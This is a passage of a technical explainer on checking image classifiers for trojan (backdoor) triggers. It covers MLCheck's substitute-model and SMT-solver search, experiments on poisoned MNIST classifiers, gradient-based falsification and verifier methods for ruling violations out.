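Random tests choose images with no indication of where the model might fail. MLCheck instead calculates which triggered inputs are likely to be violations and tries those. To do this, Sharma and colleagues train a simpler imitation of the model under test, called the substitute model, and analyse it with a logic solver. They need only black-box access to the model under test, and the winning labels are enough. The search runs as follows:

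1. The tester writes down the property.
2. MLCheck runs the model under test on random inputs and records the labels.
3. It trains the substitute on these inputs and labels.
4. It translates the substitute and the opposite of the property into one logical formula.
5. The solver looks for an input that satisfies the formula, meaning a triggered input to which the substitute gives a label other than $z$.
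6. MLCheck runs the model under test on this input. If the label is again something other than $z$, the input is a violation and MLCheck reports it.
7. If the label is $z$, the violation was false. MLCheck adds the input and its label to the training data, and retrains the substitute once it has collected several such inputs.

The tester sets a limit on the number of inputs that MLCheck may try in this way.

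### Writing the property

For a trigger with pixels $S$, values $t$ and target label $z$, the tester writes:

```python
for i in S:
    Assume('x[i] == t[i]', t, i)
Assert('mut.predict(x) == z', z)
```

Here `mut` is the model under test. The conditions are in quotation marks because Python does not evaluate them. MLCheck runs the loop, and each call adds its condition to a formula, with numbers in place of the Python variables. For the trigger in the Hypothesis example, with values 200 and 35 and target label 4, the result is

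$$x_0 = 200 \;\wedge\; x_1 = 35 \;\wedge\; \neg(\text{class} = 4).$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". MLCheck negates the last condition because it searches for an input that breaks the property.

The code resembles the Hypothesis version, but MLCheck has no images to discard. The trigger is part of the formula, so every image the solver returns contains it, however many pixels the trigger has. The tester doesn't have to write a generator or stamp the trigger onto images.

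### What an SMT solver does

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true. The simplest solvers handle variables that are true or false. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also handles other kinds, such as real numbers that the formula adds and compares. MLCheck uses Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft.

Take the formula

$$(a > 5 \;\vee\; a < 2) \;\wedge\; a + b = 4 \;\wedge\; b > 0,$$

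where $\vee$ means "or". The solver first picks one side of the "or", say $a > 5$. Then $b$ would have to be below $-1$, which contradicts $b > 0$. The solver records the conflict, so that it never tries this combination again, and moves on to $a < 2$. Now $a = 1$ and $b = 3$ satisfy everything, and the solver answers "sat" and returns these values. If every combination had led to a contradiction, the answer would have been "unsat", which amounts to a proof that no solution exists. On a hard formula, the solver may also run out of time without an answer.

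### Translating the substitute

The tester can choose between two kinds of substitute. MLCheck's default is a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single pixels and ends in a label. Each path through the tree becomes one statement. If a path has the conditions $q_1, \dots, q_k$ and ends in label $c$, the statement is

$$(q_1 \wedge q_2 \wedge \dots \wedge q_k) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class} = c.$$

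MLCheck writes this more compactly by giving each node in the tree a true-or-false variable. A node's variable is true exactly when its parent's variable is true and the condition between the two nodes holds, so paths that begin the same way share their first conditions.

The alternative is a small network of ReLU units. For unit $l$ in layer $i$, the first constraint fixes its input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant:

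$$\text{in}_l^{(i)} = \sum_j w_{jl}^{(i-1)}\, \text{out}_j^{(i-1)} + b_l^{(i)}.$$

The second constraint describes the ReLU as two cases:

$$\big(\text{in}_l^{(i)} < 0 \,\wedge\, \text{out}_l^{(i)} = 0\big) \;\vee\; \big(\text{in}_l^{(i)} \ge 0 \,\wedge\, \text{out}_l^{(i)} = \text{in}_l^{(i)}\big).$$

The last layer computes only weighted sums, which are the class scores. The predicted class is $c$ if the score for $c$ is at least as high as every other score. If two classes tie for the highest score, the solver can assign either label, so a tie in the substitute can produce a false violation.

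By default, the network has two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Its 20 ReLU units allow at most $2^{20}$ combinations of cases, or about a million, and the solver can usually rule out many of them at once. Sharma and colleagues' digit classifier has 100 hidden units, so translating it directly would allow up to $2^{100}$ combinations if those are also ReLU units.

Arithmetic with long decimal numbers also slows the solver down. Sharma and colleagues therefore keep the network's weights and constants between $-10$ and $10$, with at most three decimal places. They chose these limits after trying several. The limits make the substitute a slightly rougher approximation of the model being tested.

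### The query for the two-pixel model

Suppose a substitute has learned the two-pixel model with $w = 3.1$ exactly. The query for Z3 then looks like this:

```lisp
(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
(declare-const in1 Real)
(declare-const out1 Real)
(declare-const m Real)

; valid pixel values
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x1) (<= x1 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 x2) (<= x2 1.0)))

; the ReLU unit and the target margin
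(assert (= in1 (- x2 0.2)))
(assert (or (and (< in1 0.0) (= out1 0.0))
            (and (>= in1 0.0) (= out1 in1))))
(assert (= m (- (* 3.1 x1) 0.1 (* 4.0 out1))))

(assert (= x1 1.0))   ; the trigger is present
(assert (< m 0.0))    ; the label is not the target
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

Z3 puts the operator first, so `(- x2 0.2)` means $x_2 - 0.2$. With only two labels, the sign of the margin decides the class, and a single number can stand in for two scores. In simpler notation than Z3's own, a possible answer is:

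```
sat
x1 = 1,  x2 = 0.975,  in1 = 0.775,  out1 = 0.775,  m = -0.1
```

This is consistent with the boundary of 0.95 calculated earlier for this model. Any $x_2$ above 0.95, up to 1, is a correct answer, and Z3 returns one of them.

With $w = 3.4$, the boundary lies outside the limits on valid pixel values, so the solver returns "unsat". Without the two lines that set these limits, it would return "sat". In MLCheck, such limits depend on a setting, which matters for its results on digits.

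### A false violation and its correction

A real substitute is rarely exact. Let the model under test again be the two-pixel model with $w = 3.1$, and suppose MLCheck begins with five random inputs:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Label from the model under test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | target |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | target |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | target |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | other |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | other |

A single split separates the two labels, so the decision tree gives the target label when $x_2 \le 0.7$ and the other label when $x_2 > 0.7$. The solver now searches for an input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 > 0.7$, and it might return $x_2 = 0.8$. The model under test has a margin of $3.1 - 0.1 - 4 \times 0.6 = 0.6$ on this input, so it gives the target label and the violation is false.

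MLCheck adds the input $(1, 0.8)$ with the target label to the training data. A retrained tree could keep its first split and add a second one for bright values of $x_2$, so that it gives the other label only if $x_2 > 0.7$ and $x_1 \le 0.65$. This tree classifies all six inputs correctly, but it gives the target label whenever $x_1 = 1$, so the solver returns "unsat". The substitute no longer has any violations, although the model under test still has them everywhere above $x_2 = 0.95$.

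It helps to get more than one answer from each substitute before retraining. From the first tree, the solver could also have returned 0.9, another false violation, and then 0.97, a real one. To get more answers, MLCheck adds constraints that rule out the earlier ones. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), who introduced the method in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, found that such answers can be very similar. In their bank loan example, Z3 returned a customer with a contract length of 9, then 8, then 7, all from the same few branches of the tree. They therefore also negated the conditions along an answer's path one at a time, which forces the solver into other branches.

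The example also shows that retraining can make the substitute too likely to predict the target label for triggered inputs. Every false violation adds a triggered input with the target label to the training data. A triggered input with another label would counteract this, but finding one ends the search. The random inputs from step 2 help little because they almost never carry the trigger, so the first substitute's labels for triggered images are extrapolated from images without it. A tester could improve the first substitute by stamping the trigger onto some of the random images.

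### What a result proves

MLCheck reports a violation only after the model under test has given the input a label other than $z$. A poor substitute model, rounded weights or a tie can therefore waste the tester's time but cannot cause a false report.

If the search finds no violation, the model under test may still violate the property. The search may have reached its limit after finding only false violations, which occur in the substitute but not in the model, or it may have ended with "unsat", which proves only that the substitute satisfies the property. Neither outcome puts an upper bound on the share of violations. The rule of three gives such a bound for random tests, but it doesn't apply here because the solver's answers are not a random sample.

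Sharma and Wehrheim's experiments show that their method can miss violations. They tested whether 90 models were monotone, meaning that the prediction never falls when certain input values rise. The method found violations in 68 models but missed them in nine others, where Hypothesis or adaptive random testing found some. All nine came from two hard-to-learn datasets, and Sharma and Wehrheim suspect that the decision trees generalised differently from the models they were meant to imitate. For seven of the 90 models, the first tree was monotone, so the search stopped without testing any candidates.

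On MLCheck's web page, Sharma and colleagues suggest running the tool again with different settings if it finds no violation. This is sensible because another substitute model makes different mistakes, but finding no violation a second time still doesn't prove that none exists.

SobolBox, a black-box tool described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), has the same one-sided guarantee. It spreads test inputs evenly over the domain, improves the most extreme ones by local search, and uses Z3 to compare the resulting output range with the property. A "sat" result comes with a concrete violation, but the report calls an "unsat" result "high-confidence but unsound".

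A proof would require a different kind of simplified model. Some verification tools replace a network with an abstraction that covers everything the network can do and possibly more, so if the abstraction has no violation, neither does the network. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that some of these tools also use false violations to refine the abstraction. MLCheck similarly uses them to retrain its substitute. But a substitute trained on examples can miss behaviour that the model under test has, so an "unsat" result for the substitute does not prove that the model has no violation.

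### Why pixels matter more than depth

The solver works on a formula built from the substitute, and MLCheck only runs the model under test forwards. A network with a hundred layers takes longer to run than one with two, but the formula is the same size for both if their substitutes are the same size. The model under test doesn't have to be a neural network. Sharma and Wehrheim's 90 models, for example, came from nine learning methods.

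In *Tree Ensemble Property Verification from A Testing Perspective*, Wang, Hou and colleagues first tried to check random forests directly by combining every path in one tree with every path in the others. Ten trees with 32 leaves each have $32^{10}$ combinations, or about $10^{15}$. The direct method worked only when the number of trees and their depth added up to 15 or less. With a simpler substitute model, they could search for violations in forests of 100 trees of unlimited depth.

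Depth can still reduce accuracy indirectly. If a deep model has a complicated boundary between its labels, a small substitute approximates it poorly and the solver returns more false violations. A larger substitute may fit better, but each additional ReLU unit can double the number of cases the solver has to check. Going from 20 units to 40 raises the maximum from about a million cases to about a trillion.

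The number of pixels affects the formula directly, because the substitute needs the same inputs as the model under test. In the default network, each of the ten neurons in the first layer has one multiplication for every pixel:

| Image | Input values | Multiplications in the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10, grey | 100 | 1,000 |
| 28 by 28, grey | 784 | 7,840 |
| 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,505,280 |

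Only the trigger pixels have fixed values. The solver has to find values for all the others that satisfy the equations for one combination of ReLU cases, and it may need to repeat this for many combinations. Ten neurons are also unlikely to capture how a classifier treats a large photograph, so the tester would need more neurons and more training inputs. None of the models that Sharma and colleagues tested has more than 100 input values. The solver probably could not handle a network substitute for images with thousands of pixels.

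A decision tree is easier to handle because its formula contains only the pixels that the tree tests. But a path with eight tests constrains at most eight pixels. The solver can give the other pixels any values, and those values may well affect the output of the model under test. Using a tree therefore avoids much of the solver's work but produces more false violations.

For a large image, a tester could also fix most pixels at their values in a photograph and let the solver vary only a few dozen. Any violation found this way would be just as real, but the search would cover only images that match the photograph in the fixed pixels.

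### Earlier and later versions of the method

The idea of checking a learned imitation predates its use on classifiers. In 1999, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed black-box checking for systems such as network protocols, which move between a limited number of states. A learning program builds a state diagram from the system's responses, and a second program checks whether the diagram satisfies the property. If it does not, the violation has to be confirmed on the system itself.

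When the diagram satisfies the property, black-box checking also tests whether the diagram matches the system, and uses any difference to improve the diagram. In the two-pixel example, this would mean continuing to compare the retrained tree with the model under test after the solver returns "unsat", preferably on triggered inputs. The comparison would eventually reach an input with $x_2$ above 0.95.

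In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared checking early, incomplete diagrams with waiting for a complete one, using 77 models of real protocols and controllers. Where a complete diagram was possible, checking every intermediate one revealed violations with 3% of the queries needed when waiting. They add that nobody can be sure a learned diagram is correct without strong assumptions, such as a known limit on the number of states. That particular assumption doesn't suit a digit classifier, which has no small set of states to count.

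Sharma and Wehrheim applied the approach to machine-learning models in 2020, using only decision trees as the substitute and testing only monotonicity. They tested ten models from LightGBM, a learning method with an option that is supposed to guarantee monotone models. They found violations in two, while Hypothesis and adaptive random testing found none. The search had to retrain the tree 35 times on average for one of these two models and 18 times for the other. It needed no retraining for 27 of the study's 90 models. A trigger that nearly always works is a similarly hard case because it produces few violations.

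MLCheck followed in 2021 and added the property language and the network substitute, which made it possible to test for trojan triggers. *Property-Driven Testing of Black-Box Functions* (Sharma, Melnikov and colleagues, 2022) then extended the method from labels to numerical outputs. The substitute became a regression model, which predicts a number, and the method could also test hand-written functions. *Property-Driven Black-Box Testing of Numeric Functions* (Sharma, Melnikov and colleagues, 2023), a later summary, reports that the method found violations in 30 of 44 combinations of four learned functions and 11 properties, compared with 22 for Hypothesis. In some of the remaining 14, the property holds, so there was no violation to find.

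TEPV, the tool for random forests, treats the solver's answer as a region to search rather than as a single candidate. Wang and colleagues turn the forest into a set of weighted rules and look for a combination of rules that violates the property. This combination defines the region, and TEPV tries 1,000 inputs from it on the original forest. If none is a violation, TEPV moves to another region without retraining. Given 100 randomly generated properties per dataset, it found violations of between 58% and 75% of them, each within an hour. The forests may have satisfied some of the rest.

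Searching the first tree's region would have found a violation in the two-pixel example at once, because the region runs from $x_2 = 0.7$ to 1 and a sixth of it consists of real violations. TEPV would need a change to handle trojan triggers. It generates inputs that resemble the training data and filters out those that don't meet the property's assumption, so a trigger with exact pixel values would cause the same problem as in Hypothesis. Stamping the trigger onto the generated inputs would avoid this.

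In *Property-based Testing for Machine Learning Models* (2024), Durelli, Monteiro and colleagues generate properties automatically instead of having the tester write them. They build a decision tree from the training data and turn each of its paths into a property. For example, one path in a tree built from iris data classifies flowers with petals up to 4.95 cm long and between 0.80 and 1.65 cm wide as *Iris versicolor*. The Hypothesis library then generates flowers in this range and checks whether the model under test gives them the same label. A failure shows that the tree and the model give different labels, and either could be wrong. This method is useful when nobody has written a specification, but it doesn't test whether a known trigger always produces the target label.

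*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses a substitute model to test systems that change over time. It trains a neural network to imitate the system, then condenses the network into explicit equations. It uses optimal control instead of a logic solver to look for inputs that make these equations violate the safety requirement.

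## What did the tests find at 1,000 and 10,000 poisoned images?

Sharma and colleagues tried MLCheck on digit classifiers that they had poisoned with 1,000 or 10,000 images. With a small neural network as the substitute, MLCheck found a violation in every run at both levels. At 10,000 images, none of the other methods found any. These violations would mean that no trigger in the experiment always worked, but some or all of them may not be valid images, because the solver could choose pixel values that no real image can have.

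### The set-up

Sharma and colleagues used the 60,000 MNIST training digits, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They added either 1,000 or 10,000 poisoned images, which made up 1.6% or 14.3% of the resulting training set.

They used four triggers, T1 to T4, and two target labels, 4 and 5, which makes eight attacks. For each attack and poisoning level, they trained two networks, one with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons and one with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, giving 32 combinations in total.

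Sharma and colleagues searched for violations with four methods: MLCheck with a decision tree as the substitute, MLCheck with a network as the substitute, Hypothesis, and their own adaptive random tester. They ran each experiment 20 times and counted a run as a success if it found a violation. They set MLCheck's sample limit to 1,000 and ran everything on a dual-core laptop with 16 GB of memory.

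### How often each method succeeded

This table shows how many of 20 runs succeeded for the networks trained with 1,000 poisoned images. Hypothesis is missing because it stopped with an error every time.

| Trigger and target label | Network substitute, both shapes | Tree substitute, one layer | Tree substitute, two layers | Adaptive random, one layer | Adaptive random, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
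| T1, label 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| T1, label 5 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| T2, label 4 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| T2, label 5 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| T3, label 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| T3, label 5 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| T4, label 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| T4, label 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Adaptive random testing did well on most attacks but poorly on T2, where it succeeded in only 7 of 80 runs. It never found a violation on the one-layer networks with T2, while the usually weaker tree found five in 40 runs. Success could also depend on the target label. With T3 and two layers, adaptive random testing succeeded in every run when the target was 4 and in none when it was 5.

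With 10,000 poisoned images, the results were the same for all eight attacks and both network shapes, so totals are enough:

| Method | Successful runs, 1,000 poisoned images | Successful runs, 10,000 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| MLCheck, network substitute | 320 of 320 | 320 of 320 |
| MLCheck, tree substitute | 11 of 320 | 0 of 320 |
| Adaptive random testing | 213 of 320 | 0 of 320 |
| Hypothesis | error | error |

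The errors from Hypothesis are different from zeros, because it never got as far as testing the networks.

Twenty runs leave some uncertainty about any single combination. A method with an 86% chance of success would succeed in all 20 runs about 5% of the time, and a method with a 14% chance would fail in all 20 equally often. The totals across combinations give a more precise estimate. By the rule of three, 320 failures in a row put the average chance of success below about 1%, so the gap between the methods at 10,000 poisoned images is far too large to be due to chance.

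### Running time

Adaptive random testing took less time than MLCheck with a network substitute, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to MLCheck having to train the substitute. In the abstract of the conference version, they describe MLCheck's running time as comparable to that of specialised tools. That was true of their other experiments, but they name trojan triggers as the exception.

Counting successes per run therefore favours the slower method, because a tester could use the time saved by the adaptive random search to repeat it. For T4 with target label 5 and two layers, the adaptive random search succeeded in half its runs, so five independent runs would find a violation about 97% of the time. Repetition would help much less at 10,000 poisoned images, where the average chance of success was below 1% and even ten runs would find a violation less than 10% of the time.

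### Did any of the triggers always work?

MLCheck checks each violation on the model under test, so all 640 successful runs with the network substitute found inputs on which the trigger failed. If every combination of numbers counts as an input, none of those classifiers was vulnerable under the strict definition, including those trained on data that was one-seventh poisoned.

Sharma and colleagues did not know in advance which classifiers satisfied the attack property, so when a method found no violation, it could have missed one or there could have been none to find. The network substitute's results mostly remove this doubt by showing that violations existed in every combination.

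A small doubt remains because the methods may not have searched the same classifiers. Sharma and colleagues repeated their experiments partly because training the model under test involves chance, which suggests they trained new classifiers for each run. If so, when the tree found no violation, the classifier might not have had one, but this is unlikely to have happened often, given 640 successes out of 640.

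### Violations outside the valid pixel range

MLCheck has an option, `bound_cex`, that keeps candidates between the lowest and highest values in the training data. Sharma and colleagues switched it off for this experiment, so the property fixed the trigger pixels and left the others unrestricted. On a scale from 0 to 255, the solver could return a brightness of 900 or $-40$ for the other pixels. Running the model under test does not catch this, because a neural network returns a label for whatever numbers it receives.

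If pixel values have no limits, even a very strong trigger can fail. In the two-pixel model with a trigger weight of $w = 100$, violations still occur above about $x_2 = 25.2$, because the trigger's contribution is fixed and a bright enough second pixel always cancels it.

Larger networks of ReLU units behave similarly. Let $u$ be an image whose trigger pixels are zero, let $v$ contain the trigger and zeros elsewhere, and let $s$ be a factor that brightens $u$. Then $su + v$ is a triggered input for every $s$, and

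$$|m(su + v) - m(su)| \le K \lVert v \rVert,$$

where $K$ depends on the network's weights but not on $s$. The trigger can therefore change the margin by at most a fixed amount, however bright the rest of the image becomes.

Once $s$ is large enough, the margin $m(su)$ changes linearly with $s$. Suppose $u$ is a clean 7 and the target label is 4. The margin will probably fall as $s$ grows, because brightening the 7 strengthens the evidence for 7 over 4. If so, it eventually drops below $-K\lVert v \rVert$, and the triggered image is a violation for all larger $s$. A classifier could therefore give the target label to every valid triggered image and still fail on one that is too bright to be valid.

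The published results give success rates but none of the violating images, so they do not show whether Z3 chose pixel values outside the valid range. MLCheck's code is public, and Sharma and colleagues note on the tool's web page that it can return several violations instead of one. A tester could rerun the experiment and check whether any of the returned images are valid. The tester could also move each out-of-range pixel to the nearest valid value and run the classifier again. If the label were still wrong, the corrected image would be a valid violation.

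If MLCheck found violations with `bound_cex` turned on, they would be valid, but finding none would be inconclusive. The option takes its limits from the training data, and some pixels near the edge of a digit image are probably dark in every clean training image. If the limits apply to each pixel separately, MLCheck would search only images where those pixels are dark and skip many valid images where they are brighter.

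The evidence for valid violations is stronger at 1,000 poisoned images than at 10,000. Random testers normally draw from a fixed range of allowed values, and if the adaptive random tester used valid pixel values, it found valid violations in 13 of the 16 combinations at 1,000. At 10,000, all the violations came from the network substitute with `bound_cex` off, so the experiment does not show that those classifiers had valid violations. The two methods may also have searched different input domains, which would make the comparison of 320 successes with none less informative than it looks.

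### Why the tree did so much worse

Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference between the substitutes to accuracy, writing that with 100 pixels, a network approximates the model under test much better than a tree does. This is plausible, since the models under test were networks that combine many pixels, while a tree tests one pixel at a time. But they report only how often each substitute led to a violation. Testing the explanation directly would require measuring how often each substitute agreed with the model under test, especially on triggered images.

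Their other experiments show that the tree is not generally weaker than the network. In one, they looked for unfair decisions by models trained on census and credit data, which have 13 and 22 input values. The tree found more of these decisions than the network in 8 of 12 cases. For one classifier designed to be fair, the tree found about 121 per run on the credit data, and the network found none.

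The tree can also do well when the model under test is a neural network. Sharma and colleagues tested networks with 50 input values that had learned relationships between concepts, such as one concept including another. Across six datasets and three properties, the tree and the network each found violations in 16 of 18 cases. In each of those 16 cases, the tree succeeded in at least 80% of its runs.

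The properties in the concept experiment apply to any input, so every random input in the substitute's training data is relevant to them. The attack property in the trojan experiment applies only to images with the trigger, which are rare in random data. With 256 possible values per pixel, 1,000 random images have only a 1.5% chance of including even one with a given two-pixel trigger. A decision tree trained on such images therefore has little basis for splitting on the trigger pixels.

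This is an inferred cause of the tree's failures, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the network substitute also learns from random images. Retraining may explain the difference between the two. When the tree is retrained on false violations, it can learn a simple rule that gives every triggered image the target label, as in the two-pixel example, and the search then ends.

When pixel values have no limits, the solver is much less likely to run out of violations with a network substitute. The network consists of ReLU units, so the trigger can change its margin by only a fixed amount, as in the model under test. The solver can usually find another violation by making the other pixels more extreme, and may eventually reach values at which the model under test also fails. If this happened, `bound_cex` would affect the comparison between tree and network as well as the validity of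 the images. Running both substitutes with `bound_cex` on, and with the trigger stamped on some of their first training images, would separate the two effects.

### What the experiment left unmeasured

The study doesn't report attack success rates, so it is unclear how well the attacks worked on ordinary triggered digits. This matters most at 1,000 poisoned images. If a classifier had barely learned the trigger, violations would be common, and finding one would be weak evidence that the search method is effective. Finding one would be more impressive if the trigger worked on 99.9% of triggered test digits. Stamping the trigger onto MNIST's 10,000 test images and counting how many received the target label would have distinguished these cases with very little computation.

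The study also does not measure the violation share. A successful run shows that at least one violation exists, but the classifier could fail on a handful of triggered inputs or on most of them. The number of tests in each random run would give a rough estimate of the share. If the adaptive random tester also stopped after 1,000 tests, and its tests were independent, 20 successes in 20 runs would suggest that at least 0.2% of the images it drew from were violations. No successes in 320 runs would suggest an average below about 0.001%. The violation share could therefore have fallen by a factor of 200 or more, but these figures depend on the assumed limit.

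The network substitute's scores were already at the maximum with 1,000 poisoned images, so they cannot show whether its search became harder with 10,000. The number of candidates it tried before the first violation would be more informative. For example, it would score 20 out of 20 at both levels even if it needed two candidates with 1,000 poisoned images and 600 with 10,000.

The experiment used only two poisoning levels, so it also cannot show where the other methods begin to fail. Adaptive random testing might stop working at 2,000 poisoned images or at 9,000, and its success rate might fall gradually or suddenly. It already had difficulty with T2 at 1,000, so the failure point probably differs between triggers.

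The tools MLCheck was compared with were also weak. Hypothesis tested nothing, and Sharma and colleagues describe their adaptive random tester as a prototype. They had the networks' weights, having trained the networks themselves, but did not include a search that uses them. The experiment therefore shows that MLCheck with a network substitute did better than these two black-box tools, but not that a logic solver is the best way to find violations in a network whose weights are available.

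### Later versions and replications

The conference version appeared at ICMLA, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. Its abstract is nearly identical to the preprint's, with the same three areas of application and no new result on trojans. Sharma and colleagues' 2023 summary of the work on numerical functions includes no trojan triggers. There appears to be no published independent replication of the trojan experiment.

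## Can the network's own weights reveal a violation or rule one out?

MLCheck treats the model under test as a black box, so it has to analyse a substitute model. A tester with white-box access can analyse the original directly. Its weights determine how the target margin changes when a pixel gets brighter, so the tester can use them to adjust an image towards a violation instead of drawing new images at random. In some cases the tester can also prove that no violation exists.

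### Searching with the gradient

The gradient of the target margin contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the margin rises as that pixel gets brighter. The software that trains networks can also calculate this gradient. The search then goes as follows:

1. Take a random image or a test image and stamp the trigger on it.
2. Calculate the gradient of the target margin for every pixel outside the trigger.
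3. Move each of these pixels a small step in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. Clip any value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit.
5. Run the model. If the label is not the target, the image is a violation. Otherwise, go back to step 2, and after a fixed number of steps start again from another image.

For a pixel $i$ outside the trigger and a step size $\eta$, steps 3 and 4 amount to

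$$x_i \leftarrow \min\!\Big(1,\; \max\!\Big(0,\; x_i - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\Big)\Big).$$

The search never changes the trigger pixels, so every image it tries is a triggered input. All pixel values stay between 0 and 1. If the image must also use the 256 grey levels of an image file, the tester rounds the final values and runs the model again on the rounded image.

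In the two-pixel model with $w = 3.26$, random testing needs 299 tests for a 95% chance of finding a violation. Above $x_2 = 0.2$, the margin falls by 4 for each unit of brightness, so a search that starts at $x_2 = 0.5$ and follows this slope in steps of 0.1 reaches $x_2 = 1$ after five steps, where the margin is $-0.04$.

A search that starts at $x_2 = 0.1$ never moves, because the ReLU unit outputs zero there and the gradient is also zero. One in five random starts lands in this flat region, but three in a row do so less than 1% of the time, so restarting helps. In a large network, a search can also stop at a local minimum, where every small change raises the margin even though the margin is lower elsewhere.

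Many adversarial attacks use the same steps but keep the image close to the original photograph. The best-known version with random starts is projected gradient descent (PGD).

A search that finds no violation doesn't rule one out, because the lowest margin it reaches is only an upper limit on the true minimum. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) obtained much tighter upper limits than PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a slower kind of optimisation, so PGD had not reached the lowest margin. One benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* consists of problems with planted violations that PGD has difficulty finding.

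### Turning the property into an adversarial attack

Ready-made attack programs usually accept only one kind of problem, which is to find a slight change to an image that changes its label. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) showed in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* how to convert many other properties into this form. Their tool, DNNF, adds one layer in front of the network and two small layers behind it.

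The front layer takes inputs $v_i$ between 0 and 1 and stretches each one to the range that the property allows, from $l_i$ to $u_i$:

$$x_i = l_i + (u_i - l_i)\,v_i.$$

Shriver and colleagues do not discuss trojans, but this layer can also hold a trigger pixel fixed. Setting $l_i = u_i = t_i$ gives the pixel a range of zero width, so it equals $t_i$ however the attack program changes $v_i$. A free pixel has a range from 0 to 1, so the layer leaves it unchanged.

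The layers at the back turn a violation into a change of label. For ten digits, DNNF would split the attack property into nine problems, one for each label $c$ that could beat the target label $z$. Apart from a tiny correction for ties, the back layers calculate

$$\max\big(0,\; F_z(x) - F_c(x)\big)$$

and report a violation when the result is zero. An attack program that lowers this number is doing the gradient search described above.

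Shriver and colleagues compared four verifiers, which are programs that try to prove a property, with five adversarial attacks and a random tester. The experiment most similar to testing a trigger used 20 properties of digit classifiers that had to hold for every valid image. For example, the scores of two chosen digits had to be closer to each other than to the score of a third. PGD and a similar attack without random starts each found violations of all 20 properties, and the verifiers together found violations of 17. But the random tester also found violations of all 20, so violations were probably common.

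Using gradients made more difference on networks that steer a car from camera images with 30,000 input values. On 100 problems, the random tester found no violations, PGD found 73, and the four verifiers together found 33. The attacks' median time was 20.2 seconds on a network with 10,277 neurons and only 20.7 seconds on one with 82,669, while no verifier found a violation on the larger network.

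DNNF is still in use. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) trains a network on data and uses DNNF to search that network for violations. This approach resembles MLCheck but uses adversarial attacks in place of the logic solver.

### Proving that no violation exists

To rule out violations of the attack property, a tester needs a lower limit on the target margin that is above zero and holds for every triggered input.

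The simplest method follows ranges through the network instead of single values. In the two-pixel model, the trigger fixes $x_1$ at 1 and leaves $x_2$ anywhere between 0 and 1. The input to the ReLU unit, $x_2 - 0.2$, then lies between $-0.2$ and 0.8, and its output lies between 0 and 0.8. The margin subtracts four times this output, so

$$w - 3.3 \;\le\; m \;\le\; w - 0.1.$$

For $w = 3.4$, the lower limit on the margin is 0.1, which proves that the trigger always works. For $w = 3.1$, the limit is $-0.2$, so the proof fails. This alone does not establish a violation, because the limit may be lower than any margin the model can produce. Here, running the model at $x_2 = 1$ gives a margin of $-0.2$, which confirms the violation.

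A slightly larger model shows how the method can fail even when the property holds. Keep $w = 3.1$ and add a second ReLU unit that supports the target label on bright images:

$$m = 3 - 4\max(0,\, x_2 - 0.2) + 3\max(0,\, x_2 - 0.6).$$

The lowest margin is now 1.0, at $x_2 = 1$. The range method still gives $3 - 3.2 + 0 = -0.2$ because it combines the worst values of the two units, even though no image produces both. The first unit's worst value occurs at $x_2 = 1$, and the second's occurs only when $x_2$ is 0.6 or less.

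Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If $x_2 \le 0.6$, the second unit outputs zero and the margin is at least 1.4. If $x_2 \ge 0.6$, both units are active and the margin simplifies to $2 - x_2$, which is at least 1.0. Both lower bounds are positive, so the property holds.

Another solution is to bound each unit by a straight line in $x_2$ instead of a fixed range. For $x_2$ between 0 and 1, the first unit's output is at most $0.8x_2$, and the second unit's output is at least $x_2 - 0.6$. Putting these into the margin gives

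$$m \;\ge\; 3 - 3.2x_2 + 3(x_2 - 0.6) \;=\; 1.2 - 0.2x_2 \;\ge\; 1.0.$$

This proves the property without any cases, because the two effects of $x_2$ largely cancel before the tester takes the minimum.

Leading verifiers combine the two ideas in a procedure called branch and bound. They calculate a lower limit on the margin over the whole domain. If the limit is too low to prove the property, they split the domain and repeat the calculation on each part until they have proved every part or found a violation. Once the splits fix the state of every ReLU unit, the margin is a linear function, so its minimum can be calculated exactly. With unlimited time and exact arithmetic, the procedure gives a definite answer for any ReLU network, but each additional unit can double the number of cases. An "unsat" answer applies to the model under test, not just to a substitute as in MLCheck.

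### What size of network can verifiers handle?

The yearly VNN-COMP competition gives the best overview. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN, which uses straight-line bounds with branch and bound, came first, as it had the year before. The problems in the 2025 competition varied enormously in size:

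| Networks | What may vary | Input values | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | The whole input domain | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Logic puzzles encoded as networks | Every input, from 0 to 1 | 2 to 100 | 100 to 35,000 |
| Small vision transformers | Each input by at most 1/255 | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 |
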